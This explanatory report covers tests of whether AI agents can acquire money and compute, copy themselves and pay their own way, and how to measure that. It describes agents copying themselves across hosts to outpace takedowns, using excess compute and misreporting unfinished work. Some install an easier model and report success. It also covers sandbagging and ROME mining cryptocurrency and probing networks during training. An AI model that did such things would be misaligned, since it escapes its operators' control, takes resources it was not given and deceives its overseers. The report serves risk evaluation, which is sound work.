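When an agent loses money in a business trial, the final balance reveals little about which step went wrong. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore often write separate tests for the steps of acquiring resources, such as creating a wallet, passing an identity check, renting a machine and installing a model on it. Each test has its own instructions, starting conditions and pass mark.

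### Why evaluators split the problem

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed an early set of such tasks in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how far agents were from "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). An agent capable of ARA can make money, use it to get more computing power, install itself on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. The definition doesn't require the agent to steal its own weights (the model's trained parameters) from its developer, because somebody else may already have leaked them.

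METR deliberately picked twelve tasks that it thought were easier than ARA. An agent that could replicate in messy real conditions should pass most or all of them, so an agent that fails most of them is probably a long way from ARA. Passing all twelve would not show that an agent is capable of ARA, because it might still be unable to combine the skills.

Splitting the problem into separate tasks also lets evaluators test later steps even when agents fail at an earlier one. METR's agents often failed to create accounts with email providers and similar services. If every task had started with a sign-up form, many runs would have ended there, and METR would have learned little about whether agents could configure a server. METR therefore supplied the accounts for most tasks. The drawback is that an agent using a supplied account can show only that it can provision a machine, not that it can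 obtain one on its own.

Separate tasks are also easier to run safely than an open-ended instruction to make money by any means, which might lead an agent to defraud someone. In METR's tests, a human overseer checked actions that would affect the outside world and occasionally simulated the outcome instead of letting the agent go ahead.

### METR's results in 2023

METR built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3, and gave each of them all twelve tasks, for 48 runs. A person graded every run as complete, partially complete or not complete. When a model refused a task, the overseer edited the refusal into a statement such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. METR was testing whether the agents could do the tasks, not whether they were inclined to. One agent's standard prompt gave it the ultimate goal of controlling as many resources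 as possible.

The agents completed nine of the 48 runs. All nine were on the four easiest kinds of task: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a figure on Wikipedia.

None of the agents set up a working Bitcoin wallet. One created a wallet but could not use it because it got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to access the wallet's credentials. The others could not fix the errors in their commands.

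METR also asked the agents to install GPT-J, a small open model, on a server rented through an Amazon account that METR supplied. The most successful agent started a large server and downloaded a relevant code repository, which counted as a partial pass. Another failed because it never tried a smaller server, and a third did not save the key it needed to log in to its server.

In a different task, which required web hosting, one agent tried to sign up with two companies by itself. A security check deterred it at the first, and at the second it kept clicking the wrong part of the page. In another task, METR asked an agent to make sure its scaffold would restart after a crash. The agent issued a command that would have shut down its own scaffold if the real scaffold had been running on that machine.

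Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these four agents were far from ARA, but warned against applying the result to other agents or later models. Better scaffolds or further training could make the same model more capable. They saw a hint of this when the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, even though OpenAI's additional training was meant to make the model helpful and harmless. The models are now more than three years old, so the scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

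### Milestones and bits of help

Google ran similar tests on its own models. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, states that agents built on them were not close to succeeding at most tasks related to acquiring resources and improving themselves.

A pass rate near zero doesn't show whether a model failed at the first command or the last. Google DeepMind researchers addressed this in 2024 with a set of "self-proliferation" challenges that they scored in several ways. In *Gemma 2*, Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues (2024) gave ten of them to Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, and compared it with two larger Google models. The challenges included setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server and installing a Bitcoin wallet, which was the easiest.

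| Model | Challenges passed from start to finish | Challenges with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |

A milestone is a smaller step within a challenge, and Google also tested each milestone individually. The last column shows how much information an expert would have to provide for the model to complete every challenge. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a model proposes eight next steps and an expert picks the right one, the expert has supplied three bits, because three yes-or-no questions can single out one option in eight. A model needs many more bits if an expert has to dictate long commands than if the expert only occasionally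 has to choose between good options.

The three models had the same start-to-finish score, but Gemini 1.5 Pro could do over half of the smaller steps, compared with about a third for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and it needed 15% less help. These differences can help predict when a model will first pass a whole challenge. Gemini 1.5 Pro still needed a lot of help for an autonomous agent, about 1,100 bits per challenge.

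OpenAI found a similar gap between performance on smaller tasks and on full ones. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o1 model on a few full tasks and twelve smaller ones taken from them. In one full task, the agent had to get the open-weight model Mistral 7B running on a server and answering requests. The models did well on the smaller tasks but passed none of the full ones. OpenAI's staff read the runs that appeared to have passed and found that the agents had left major parts undone without mentioning it. In several runs, the agent had installed an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. An automatic check that only tested whether some model was answering could easily have counted these runs as successes.

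Google's July 2025 safety summary in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) no longer lists self-proliferation as a risk area. The four areas it lists are weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims). Tests of hacking and machine learning research overlap with some of the old self-proliferation challenges, since both involve working on a server, but they are a poor substitute for testing whether an agent can set up a wallet and pay a host. The summary has no result comparable to the 0 out of 10 from 2024.

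### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested these abilities more systematically with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that includes passing the identity checks of financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers eleven of the tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

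The eleven tasks cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it, and staying there. AISI also compared the five best models of mid-2025 by type of task. They were best at obtaining compute and money, and had more trouble copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. METR's agents could not produce a usable wallet in 2023, so the early stages seem to have become much easier for agents in two years, though the two organisations used different tasks.

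AISI's tasks are simplified, and in the real world an agent would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI considered it unlikely that the models it tested would manage that. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to. Outsiders would struggle to judge how much easier the tests are than reality, because AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

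The published scores may also be too low. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, and it found that the best scaffolds from other developers improved results considerably on a separate programming benchmark. The models in the replication results are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better on the same eleven tasks.

A model might also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. The monitor found no model reasoning about underperforming, although a few models noticed that they were in a test and changed their behaviour. Sandbagging is therefore unlikely to explain the low early scores, but the monitor could have missed a model that kept such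 reasoning out of its written thoughts.

### What separate scores imply about the whole

Suppose an agent has to create a wallet, open an account with a host, rent a machine, install its scaffold and connect the scaffold to a model. If it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An agent that scores 80% when the steps are tested separately would therefore fail the whole task about two times in three.

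Google's results fit this pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the milestones, and each challenge had an average of 4.5 milestones. If every milestone were equally hard, the model would have about a 7% chance of completing a typical challenge. We would expect it to complete fewer than one of the ten challenges, and it completed none.

An agent outside a test can try again, though. If it gets three independent tries at each step, the probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. It then passes each step 99.2% of the time and all five steps 96% of the time. In general, an agent that has *k* independent tries at each of *n* steps, and succeeds on each try with probability *p*, completes all the steps with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*.

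| Success at each of five steps | Chance of completing all five, one try each | Three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 72% |
| 80% | 33% | 96% |
| 95% | 77% | 99.9% |
| 100% at four steps, 0% at the fifth | 0% | 0% |

The last row has the same average success per step as the second, 80%, but the agent can never finish because it always fails at least one step. An identity check can be such a step. If a host requires a passport and the agent has none, the host will reject the agent no matter how well it plans or how many times it tries.

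A published average can hide such a barrier. A model that passes every task 60% of the time would score 60%, and according to the table it would have a 72% chance of completing five steps with three tries at each. A model that always passes three tasks in five and always fails the other two would also score 60%, but it would have no chance of completing all five. AISI's breakdown by stage helps, but each stage still combines several tasks, so models could do well on average at obtaining compute and still fail cloud providers' identity checks every time.

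AISI normally repeats each task ten times per model, which is too few to tell an impossible step from a difficult one. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would fail all ten about 35% of the time. The difference matters for an agent that can keep trying all week, because the same model would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

Repeated tries are often not independent either. More than half of the tasks that one of METR's agents didn't complete ended in a repetitive loop. METR also ran its models at "temperature 0", where a model always chooses its most likely continuation, so starting again from the same point would have produced much the same mistake. If an agent fails a step in 20% of cases because it misreads a particular form the same way every time, its success rate is still 80% after three tries, and its chance of completing five such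 steps is still 33%.

The agent must also notice when it has failed. Some of METR's agents invented results and reported them as real, and an agent that believes it has already rented a server won't try again. Some failures can't be undone by trying again, such as when Lobstar Wilde sent tokens to a stranger.

A fixed barrier stops an agent only if the agent can't reach the goal another way. Bewick's agent faced no identity check at LNVPS, and the Stripe and Cloudflare service relies on the sponsor's identity. The same model could score zero at a host that requires documents but do very well with a sponsor who already has an account there. The score for this step therefore depends on the host's rules and the sponsor's help as well as the model's skill.

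### Copying onto machines that researchers supply

Some experiments assume that the agent already has a machine. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested whether agents built on 32 open-weight models could copy themselves in full, including the model's weights. A proprietary model such as o1 would not have suited the test, because the copy would still have relied on OpenAI's servers.

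The researchers told each agent to replicate itself in a container, an isolated software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The instructions included a web address and login credentials. The agent sent the credentials to a login service, which started the container. It then had to transfer its weights and scaffold, install any missing software, and start both the model and the scaffold. The researchers had left some necessary packages off the installation list so that the agent would have to identify them. They counted a trial as a success if the copy was running and responded to a greeting.

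Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Two of them, from the developers Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded seven times. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

Pan and colleagues label the login "resource acquisition" in their list of milestones, which makes the experiment sound broader than it was. Elsewhere in the paper they state that they provided the computing resources, and they treat acquiring resources and self-replication as separate abilities. The second description is more accurate, because the agent paid nothing and did not have to find a seller or open an account. The container was on the same physical server as the original agent, which ran on seven of the server's eight graphics processors while the copy ran on the eighth. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for renting a processor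 of this class, the eighth would cost $1,440 a month, which the agent did not have to earn.

The result is still significant for the copying stage, which AISI found to be one of the harder ones. Pan and colleagues think that OpenAI and Google underestimated their models by using weaker scaffolds. Their own scaffold prompted the model at each step to list what it still lacked and to plan three steps ahead. That may well have helped, but the tasks also differed. Pan's agents copied files already next to them into an environment much like their own, whereas Google's agents had to set up an unfamiliar model on a cloud server. AISI doesn't disclose enough about its copying tasks for a close comparison.

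Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a related test without telling the agent to copy itself, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They placed each agent in a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a program that starts and stops software across them, and told the agent to keep its own service available. An automatic process kept reducing the number of running instances of that service. The process soon removed any instances the agent added, so the agent could succeed only by creating a separate deployment that the process did not affect.

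Most of the 21 model variants noticed the problem and started extra instances, but 14 never created a working separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created one most often, in 70% of its runs without extended reasoning and 40% with it. The test dates from 2026, but the models were released between 2024 and mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence of what today's leading models can do.

Several models also used far more computing power than the job required. Claude Sonnet 4 went beyond three instances in 90% of its runs. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already created a stable copy, but it created another deployment when it detected that the original service was still shrinking. In an earlier version of the test, where agents had to handle a changing volume of requests, larger models in the same family tended to copy themselves more. But some highly capable models stayed within their limits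 every time.

Liu and colleagues define self-replication as copying the model's weights, code and runtime environment. The agents running on Claude or GPT-4o cannot have done this, since the laboratory didn't have those models' weights. They must have started more copies of the surrounding software, all of them calling a model on its developer's servers. Bewick's agent did much the same, but it also paid for the server, whereas the laboratory's agents had permission to use machines already in its cluster.

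Starting another copy on a cluster with spare capacity costs the operator little. But some operators set their clusters to rent more machines automatically when the existing ones fill up. Unnecessary copies would then lead to new rentals, though these would use the operator's account and money.

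## Agents that must cover their own running costs

In those experiments someone else always paid for the machines. An agent that had to pay for its own would need a regular income, and it would stop when the money ran out. Developers have built several systems that work this way, and a research group in Japan has kept six such agents running for months. A long run does not prove that an agent supports itself, because its owner's money can also keep it online.

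### What counts as self-sovereign

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues defined a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It needs four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
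- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money, compute credits or paid services to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that decide only how to pursue a top-level goal set by their developer, such as surviving or making money. They describe four levels leading up to such agents.

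| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts, compute and money from a sponsor | The sponsor, by ending the process or revoking credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control funds and earn at least its running costs | The host, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on other hosts and pass on its keys and memory | Takedowns that outpace new copies, or new platform rules that its methods can't handle |
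| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own code and strategy, test the changes and undo bad ones | In theory, no single company or administrator |

Real systems don't have to develop in this order, so a system can look like level 3 while failing the test for level 2. Pan's agents in Shanghai copied themselves, which is a level 3 skill, without earning anything. The agent in the Alby case rented a server for a second agent with money it had almost certainly not earned.

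### Breaking even and staying ahead of takedowns

The test for level 2 is whether the agent is self-funding. Qu and colleagues write this as a break-even condition over a chosen period:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent whose expected revenue exceeds its costs can still go broke. Suppose an agent costs $5 a day to run and depends on bounties, which are rewards for solving posted problems. Each day it has a 1-in-50 chance of winning $300, so its expected revenue is $6 a day. If it starts with $100, it can run for 20 days without a win, and the chance that it wins nothing in that time is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If it starts with $600, it can run for 120 days, and the chance that it wins nothing falls to about 9%.

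Level 3's persistence condition is that the agent must, on average, start new copies faster than others take them down. If each copy starts two more a month on average, and hosts close each copy after a month on average, the number of copies should grow quickly. But a lineage that begins with a single copy still has a 50% chance of dying out, because the first takedown may come before the agent has spread. In the simplest model, where each copy's fate is independent of the others', a lineage that begins with *n* copies has a (takedown rate ÷ copying rate)^*n* chance of extinction. Starting with five copies would reduce that chance to about 3%. The risk is much higher if all the copies rent from one company, because the company could close them together.

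The two conditions are connected because copies cost money, and an agent that only breaks even never saves enough to start one. Suppose a new copy needs $36, enough for a month of server rental and an hour of inference a day, and its parent has $12 a month left over. The parent can afford one copy every three months, so the lineage will shrink if the average copy lasts less than three months.

### Always on or mostly asleep

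Running an agent constantly costs about $720 a month, nearly all of it for the model rather than the server, so an agent can cut its bill sharply by staying idle most of the time.

Agents of this kind usually have a heartbeat, a timer that wakes them at set intervals to look for work. As the crypto outlet Bankless explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, every wake-up uses inference, even when the agent finds nothing to do. The table assumes that each wake-up takes one minute and that activity costs $1 an hour.

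| Wake-up interval | Active time per day | Inference per 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| Never sleeps | 24 hours | $720 |
| 5 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes | $144 |
| 30 minutes | 48 minutes | $24 |
| 1 hour | 24 minutes | $12 |

Sleeping more always cuts an agent's bill, but it makes the agent profitable only if the hours it gives up were earning less than they cost. If an active hour costs $1 and brings in $1.50, the agent needs 12 active hours a month to pay for a $6 server. If an hour brings in only 80 cents, each one adds 20 cents to the loss, and no schedule can make the agent profitable. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could be profitable in one narrow kind of work or during occasional active periods, which is easier than earning around the clock.

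Qu and colleagues cite an agent that Luis Benavides described on LinkedIn in 2025. It published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or about ten cents a post. They don't give its running time or costs. If inference cost a dollar an hour, running nonstop for the week would have cost $168 and left about $32 for all other costs, while running for only 40 hours would have left about $160. One week's income also doesn't show whether the agent could keep earning that much.

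A similar effort, described in TrendHarvest's *Build in Public*, went much worse. Its group of agents published at least 313 articles in a week and made 34 digital products, but the effort cost about $1,000 and earned nothing. Reddit banned the agents' account, and no affiliate programme (which pays a website for sending it buyers) had accepted them. TrendHarvest says it had confused output with distribution. This is also a self-report, but both cases suggest that the cost of writing an article matters less than whether anybody reads it.

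### Conway's Automaton

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen presented Conway, a project that builds the break-even condition into the scaffold. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, traces the idea to Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which simple rules produce complex patterns. The agent software is called Automaton, and Conway Research's *Automaton*, its documentation, describes how it works:

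1. A person starts the program and enters a name, a first instruction (the "genesis prompt") and their own wallet address. The software generates a wallet for the agent and uses it to obtain an API key.
2. The agent works in a loop and receives its credit balance at every turn. A separate program keeps checking the balance while the loop sleeps.
3. When credit runs low, the agent changes to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks. When credit is critical, it uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of revenue.
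4. When the balance reaches zero, the agent stops.
5. An agent that does well can rent another machine, put money in a new wallet, write a genesis prompt and start a copy there.

The third step, switching to a cheaper model, makes the money last longer. But the cheaper model is probably worse at finding work, and the agent switches to it when it most needs income.

An Automaton can edit its own code, except for a short "constitution" that every copy inherits. The constitution forbids harming people, even to survive, and allows the agent to earn money only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily. Protecting the file keeps the agent from rewriting these rules, but only a record of its behaviour could show whether it follows them when it is nearly out of money.

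Conway Research calls Automaton the first AI that can earn its own existence. The documentation explains in detail how this works but contains no earnings figures for any agent. It also includes a command that lets the creator add funds, so an Automaton that has run for months may not have covered its own costs. Conway Research has a financial interest too, since it sells servers and model access to these agents through its own service, Conway Cloud, and is paid the same whether the money comes from an agent's customers or its owner. Bankless reported that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had objected to the project, and noted that Conway Cloud had yet to prove itself at any meaningful scale.

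*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post reportedly written by Tiphis, an agent on Conway Cloud, looks back on more than 230 hours of running. The agent had about $7.61 in credits left. Under the heading "Revenue Models That Actually Work", the post lists writing articles for tips, selling access to tools and similar ideas, but gives no figure for what any of them earned. It does report that switching from GPT-4 to smaller models cut inference costs by about 90%.

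The same agent had started 371 "child agents", roughly one every 37 minutes. That is a very high copying rate, but the children were short-lived workers that the agent set up for particular tasks. All of them had stopped, some because the agent had given them too little money, so a lineage can fail without anyone shutting down its copies.

### Build or Die

The platform Build or Die offered a similar arrangement to the public. An owner chose a goal and a model and paid a deposit. The agent got a small virtual machine, a wallet, an email address and a public web address where it could sell services over x402. Every wake-up reduced the deposit. When the deposit reached zero, the owner had 24 hours to add money before the platform shut the agent down permanently.

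Build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) gives figures from April for the eight public agents that had spent the most. Over 37 days they spent $51.73 on 3,268 wake-ups, or 1.6 cents per wake-up. That is about $5 a month per agent, far below the $720 for running one constantly. The platform warned that an agent that woke often and used an expensive model could cost $200 to $2,000 a month.

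The agents earned less than $5, and none of the services listed on the platform came close to covering its agent's costs. The busiest paid service, which tracked transfers between blockchains, had received 32 calls at one cent each. Its agent had spent $6.96, so these payments covered less than 5% of its costs. To break even, it would have needed 696 calls in those 37 days, or about 19 a day. The platform nevertheless answers the question of whether agents can earn money with "Yes — and many do", and says that agents that cover their costs keep running indefinitely.

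By June the tracker's calls had risen to 80, according to its own post on build or die's *Live Bots* page. The 14 agents then running had between them handled 324 calls over 10,906 wake-ups. If most calls cost one cent and a wake-up still cost 1.6 cents, they had taken in a little over $3 and spent about $170. Several agents described their customers as other bots on the platform and were still looking for outside buyers. The agents paid each other with money their owners had deposited, much as the agents in Abu Dhabi traded credits the organiser had loaded into their wallets.

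The platform Build or die is best known for *The Graveyard*, a page that listed 66 stopped agents in May 2026, each with a short epitaph. One agent had started up 950 times to offer a service that nobody used. Another spent $2.61 building a site where people would earn $5 for watching an advertisement.

The graveyard is a poor measure of how often agents fail to cover their costs, though. Among the first 20 entries, six are labelled "budget exhausted" and five "user killed", meaning the owner ended the run. The others have no label. One owner shut down an agent that had just received its first call. Some entries look like test runs, such as "Pool Test Bot", which repeatedly wrote the date to a file. Owners could also start their first agent with free credit, so many may have had little reason to keep it running.

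The model an agent ran on also mattered. In *build or die*, a Product Hunt launch post by the platform's maker, Raven counted 23 agents, 13 of which had already stopped. One had spent $11 a day on a Claude Sonnet model and lasted less than a week. At one cent a call, it would have needed 1,100 calls a day to cover that cost.

The platform didn't last either. By October 2026, build or die's home page, *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*, listed "Season One" as offline. An agent that had covered all its costs there would have lost its server like the others, which is the weakness Qu and colleagues attribute to level 2.

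### Looking for outside buyers

Two other trials measured outside income more directly. In the first, five agents traded with one another on a small platform called the Colony. They published 284 reports and other documents, priced at ten cents or less, and made 85 purchases, all from each other. Void Stitch, in *Inside an AI-agent economy*, reports that no human bought anything. Three of the agents sent 57 personalised emails to people who might be interested and got no confirmed reply.

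Void Stitch, one of the agents, concludes that the documents were good and that people ignored the emails because an unknown AI had sent them. The lack of replies doesn't establish this. If 2% of strangers normally answered such an email, 57 emails would still get no reply 32% of the time. No one tested whether the documents would have sold under a human name.

The second trial has the best evidence in this group. In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an agent 21.5 USDC, a server and the task of paying for itself. His Manifund funding request, *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, reports that the wallet held 22.61 USDC a month later. The agent had earned 1.11 USDC, all from bounties that people had posted. He read the balance from the blockchain because he had already caught an error in his spreadsheet.

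The agent's work seems to have been good. It made 50 bounty submissions with no rejections and took first place twice, once against 128 people. But by its operator's estimate the server cost about $10 a day, or $300 for the month, which is 270 times what the agent earned. He puts the shortfall at about 125 times, which doesn't fit his own figures. The agent kept running because he paid for the server himself. Otherwise its wallet would have been empty in about two days.

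He also checked the public registry of x402 services and found 15,155 listings that together took in about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service earned 68% of that. The median listing earned two cents a month, so an agent would need about 300 of them to pay for a $6 server, not counting inference. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering services but no recorded contracts. Being good at the work doesn't help an agent much when there are so few buyers. He acknowledges that a test with one agent run by one person can't show whether the market or the agent was the problem.

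### Sami and the OpenLife experiment

The most widely repeated success story comes from Japan. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that researchers gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money and shut down. The sixth, Sami, supposedly kept running by looking for bounties on GitHub, bidding for jobs and selling books. Enterprise DNA took the story from a single thread on X and advised readers to treat the details with caution until they saw the primary source.

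That source, the research paper *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), contradicts the story. The researchers gave six agents $600 each, and none earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept the agents running with $15 a day, which they call a basic income. All six remained active until the study period ended in mid-June. Sami differed from the others mainly in being the first agent and the paper's main example.

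*$600 to Live* (sami, 2026) describes Sami, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that started with enough money for thirty days and the instruction "Live freely". The researchers used OpenClaw and added a long-term memory, programs that watched for messages and payments, and programs that suggested what to do next.

An early mistake was to have the heartbeat wake Sami every five minutes, even overnight when it had nothing to do. Sami later estimated that this used 85% of its budget, and the researchers confirm that most of the daily allowance went on waking up and going back to sleep. They then lengthened the interval.

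In late April the researchers removed OpenClaw's instruction not to seek self-preservation or resources, and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents then did much more without prompting, but they still didn't earn enough to cover their running costs. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' limited ability to sustain work they had set themselves and an internet that gives agents almost no way to earn money. They found that a model that is competent at solving a given problem is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it running.

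In the one sale the paper records, a stranger paid $5 in mid-June for a short book that Sami had compiled from 20 of its essays. The $5 covered eight hours of running costs at $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues call it the first income that an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned.

Sami's blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) reports an earlier and larger payment of $50, which the agent received in its second week for building a bot for a client. The researchers may have left this out because they arranged the job, but neither account confirms or rules this out. With both payments, Sami had earned $55 by mid-June, less than four days' allowance.

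The blog also corrects the popular story of how Sami survived, which credits attempts that failed. Sami bid for jobs, but a marketplace for agents rejected every bid. Two publishing sites banned or suspended its accounts, and samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* adds a suspension from GitHub.

The researchers helped the agents a good deal. They created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested, because an agent could not get past phone verification and similar checks. They write that they did not direct the agents' daily behaviour. But sami openlife, in *I'm an AI Agent Who Submitted 4 Bounty PRs in One Night*, writes that a human gave it access to GitHub and told it to go and make money.

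The researchers also have a stake in the idea. Lead author Atsushi Masumori works partly for Their Inc., which sami openlife's *Day 6* describes as a company building infrastructure for AI to take part in society. The post announces that Sami has become a founding member. The paper's statement that the agents don't sustain themselves is more believable because it goes against that interest.

By August, Sami was offering three volumes of essays at $5 each. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (Samiopenlife, 2026) links to all three but gives no sales figures. If the allowance was still $15 a day, Sami would have to sell three copies a day to replace it, and more after the payment platform's fees.

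### Which agents people hear about

Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent $50, and one agent in 200 makes a profit because a post about it happens to spread. The five owners who profit have a good story to publish, while most of the other 995 switch their agents off and never mention them. Someone who reads only the five stories would badly overestimate the chance of success. Counting every agent that started avoids this survivorship bias. OpenLife makes that possible by reporting on all six of its agents. The graveyard also helps, even though it is unclear why the agents in it failed, because it keeps a public record of agents that their owners would probably have forgotten.

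Publicity can also produce income directly. *I gave my AI agent $50*, a post on the site Indie Hackers, describes an agent that earned enough to buy its own computer by selling a pay-what-you-want PDF. Its owner found that the story of the experiment got 13 times as many views as posts about its results, and believed that buyers were "voting for the experiment". The sales depended on the agent's novelty, so later agents that ask for help buying a computer are unlikely to do as well. The computer was also a one-time expense, whereas inference is a recurring one.

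Accounts of failure are also biased, because an agent that needs donations has a reason to look poor, just as a company selling agents has a reason to make them look profitable. Sami's posts about its losses end with a request to buy its essays, and the Polish developer was asking for $8,000 to continue his measurements.

Accounts written by agents need particular care because a model can produce a precise figure without measuring anything. On day 58, samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* put Sami's total costs at $870, which is 58 days at $15. The blog gave a total of $2,370 on both day 75 and day 79, which is 79 days at $30. These totals seem to come from multiplying an assumed daily rate. Under the researchers' terms of $600 plus $15 a day from 9 May, Sami could have spent at most about $1,035 by 6 June, the date of the day-75 post. Sami earned a small fraction of its costs on any of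 these figures, but if it had been close to breaking even, an error this large could have made a loss look like a profit.

Anyone can check what the Polish developer's agent received, because its wallet is public. But the wallet doesn't show the cost of a server that somebody pays for by card, and the developer never measured that cost exactly. A convincing claim that an agent funds itself would need the wallet's history, invoices from the host and the model provider, and some evidence that the payments into the wallet didn't come from the agent's owner.

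## Taking money or compute without being asked

The developers in those trials wanted their agents to bring in money, but an agent can also take money or compute that nobody asked it to get. Its owner may learn of this only from a bill or a security alert. News reports often describe this as an AI "going rogue", a label that covers very different behaviour, from buying a useful tool without checking first to breaking a rule to keep running.

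### Permission and purpose

A developer might ask an agent on Friday to convert 10,000 videos by Monday, using a server she already rents. The agent could get more compute in any of four ways.

| Case | What the agent does | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Rents a second server because she told it to | Her instruction mentions the purchase |
| Means to an ordered goal | Rents a second server unasked, because one is too slow | It rents nothing when the first server is fast enough |
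| Forbidden | Uses a colleague's cloud account after she told it to stay on her server | A rule excluded this, and the agent had seen the rule |
| Own continuation | Finishes the videos, then rents a server and moves its scaffold there | It keeps acquiring compute that the task no longer needs |

A single act can belong to two cases, because the forbidden case depends on whether the agent had permission and the others depend mainly on why it acted. For example, an agent that uses the colleague's account to meet the Monday deadline breaks a rule to reach a goal it was given.

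Investigators can usually tell from records whether an agent had permission. They need the full prompt, the scaffold's rules and the access controls, and they have to check that the agent had seen the relevant rule. An agent has disobeyed its developer if it read her spending limit and then looked for a way around it, but exceeding a limit she never mentioned is a mistake.

The agent's purpose is harder to establish. Its written reasoning may give a reason, such as that one server won't finish by Monday, but that reasoning can be incomplete or wrong about what led to the action. Repeating the task under changed conditions gives better evidence. The investigator could supply a much faster server and see whether the agent still rents another. She could also tell the agent that a second copy of it will take over at midnight and finish the videos. An agent trying only to finish the videos would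 then have no reason to pay for its own server past midnight. If it still pays in most repetitions, it is probably trying to keep itself running.

An agent that earns money to keep itself running may still be doing what a person ordered. Automaton, for example, stops when its balance reaches zero, so whoever starts one has in effect told it to earn enough to keep running.

Published cases often lack the records needed to judge whether an agent acted without being asked. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, from March 2026, mentions an OpenClaw agent that "decided without prompting to find a job". Dan Botero, head of engineering at the AI integration company Anon, built the agent. Without his instructions to it, a reader can't tell whether it looked for a job in order to do something he had asked for.

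### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

The Axios article is mainly about ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team. ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. On some blockchains, computers compete to solve a calculation and the network pays the winner in new coins, so mining turns computing power directly into money. A miner doesn't need customers or an identity check, and mining costs the miner nothing if the processors belong to someone else.

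The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), is the main first-hand account. The team trained ROME, a language model, to carry out programming and other multi-step tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. A program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

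Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, which the team later traced to the AI agent it was training. Some looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over multiple runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team also found in the model's logs that the agent had started these actions.

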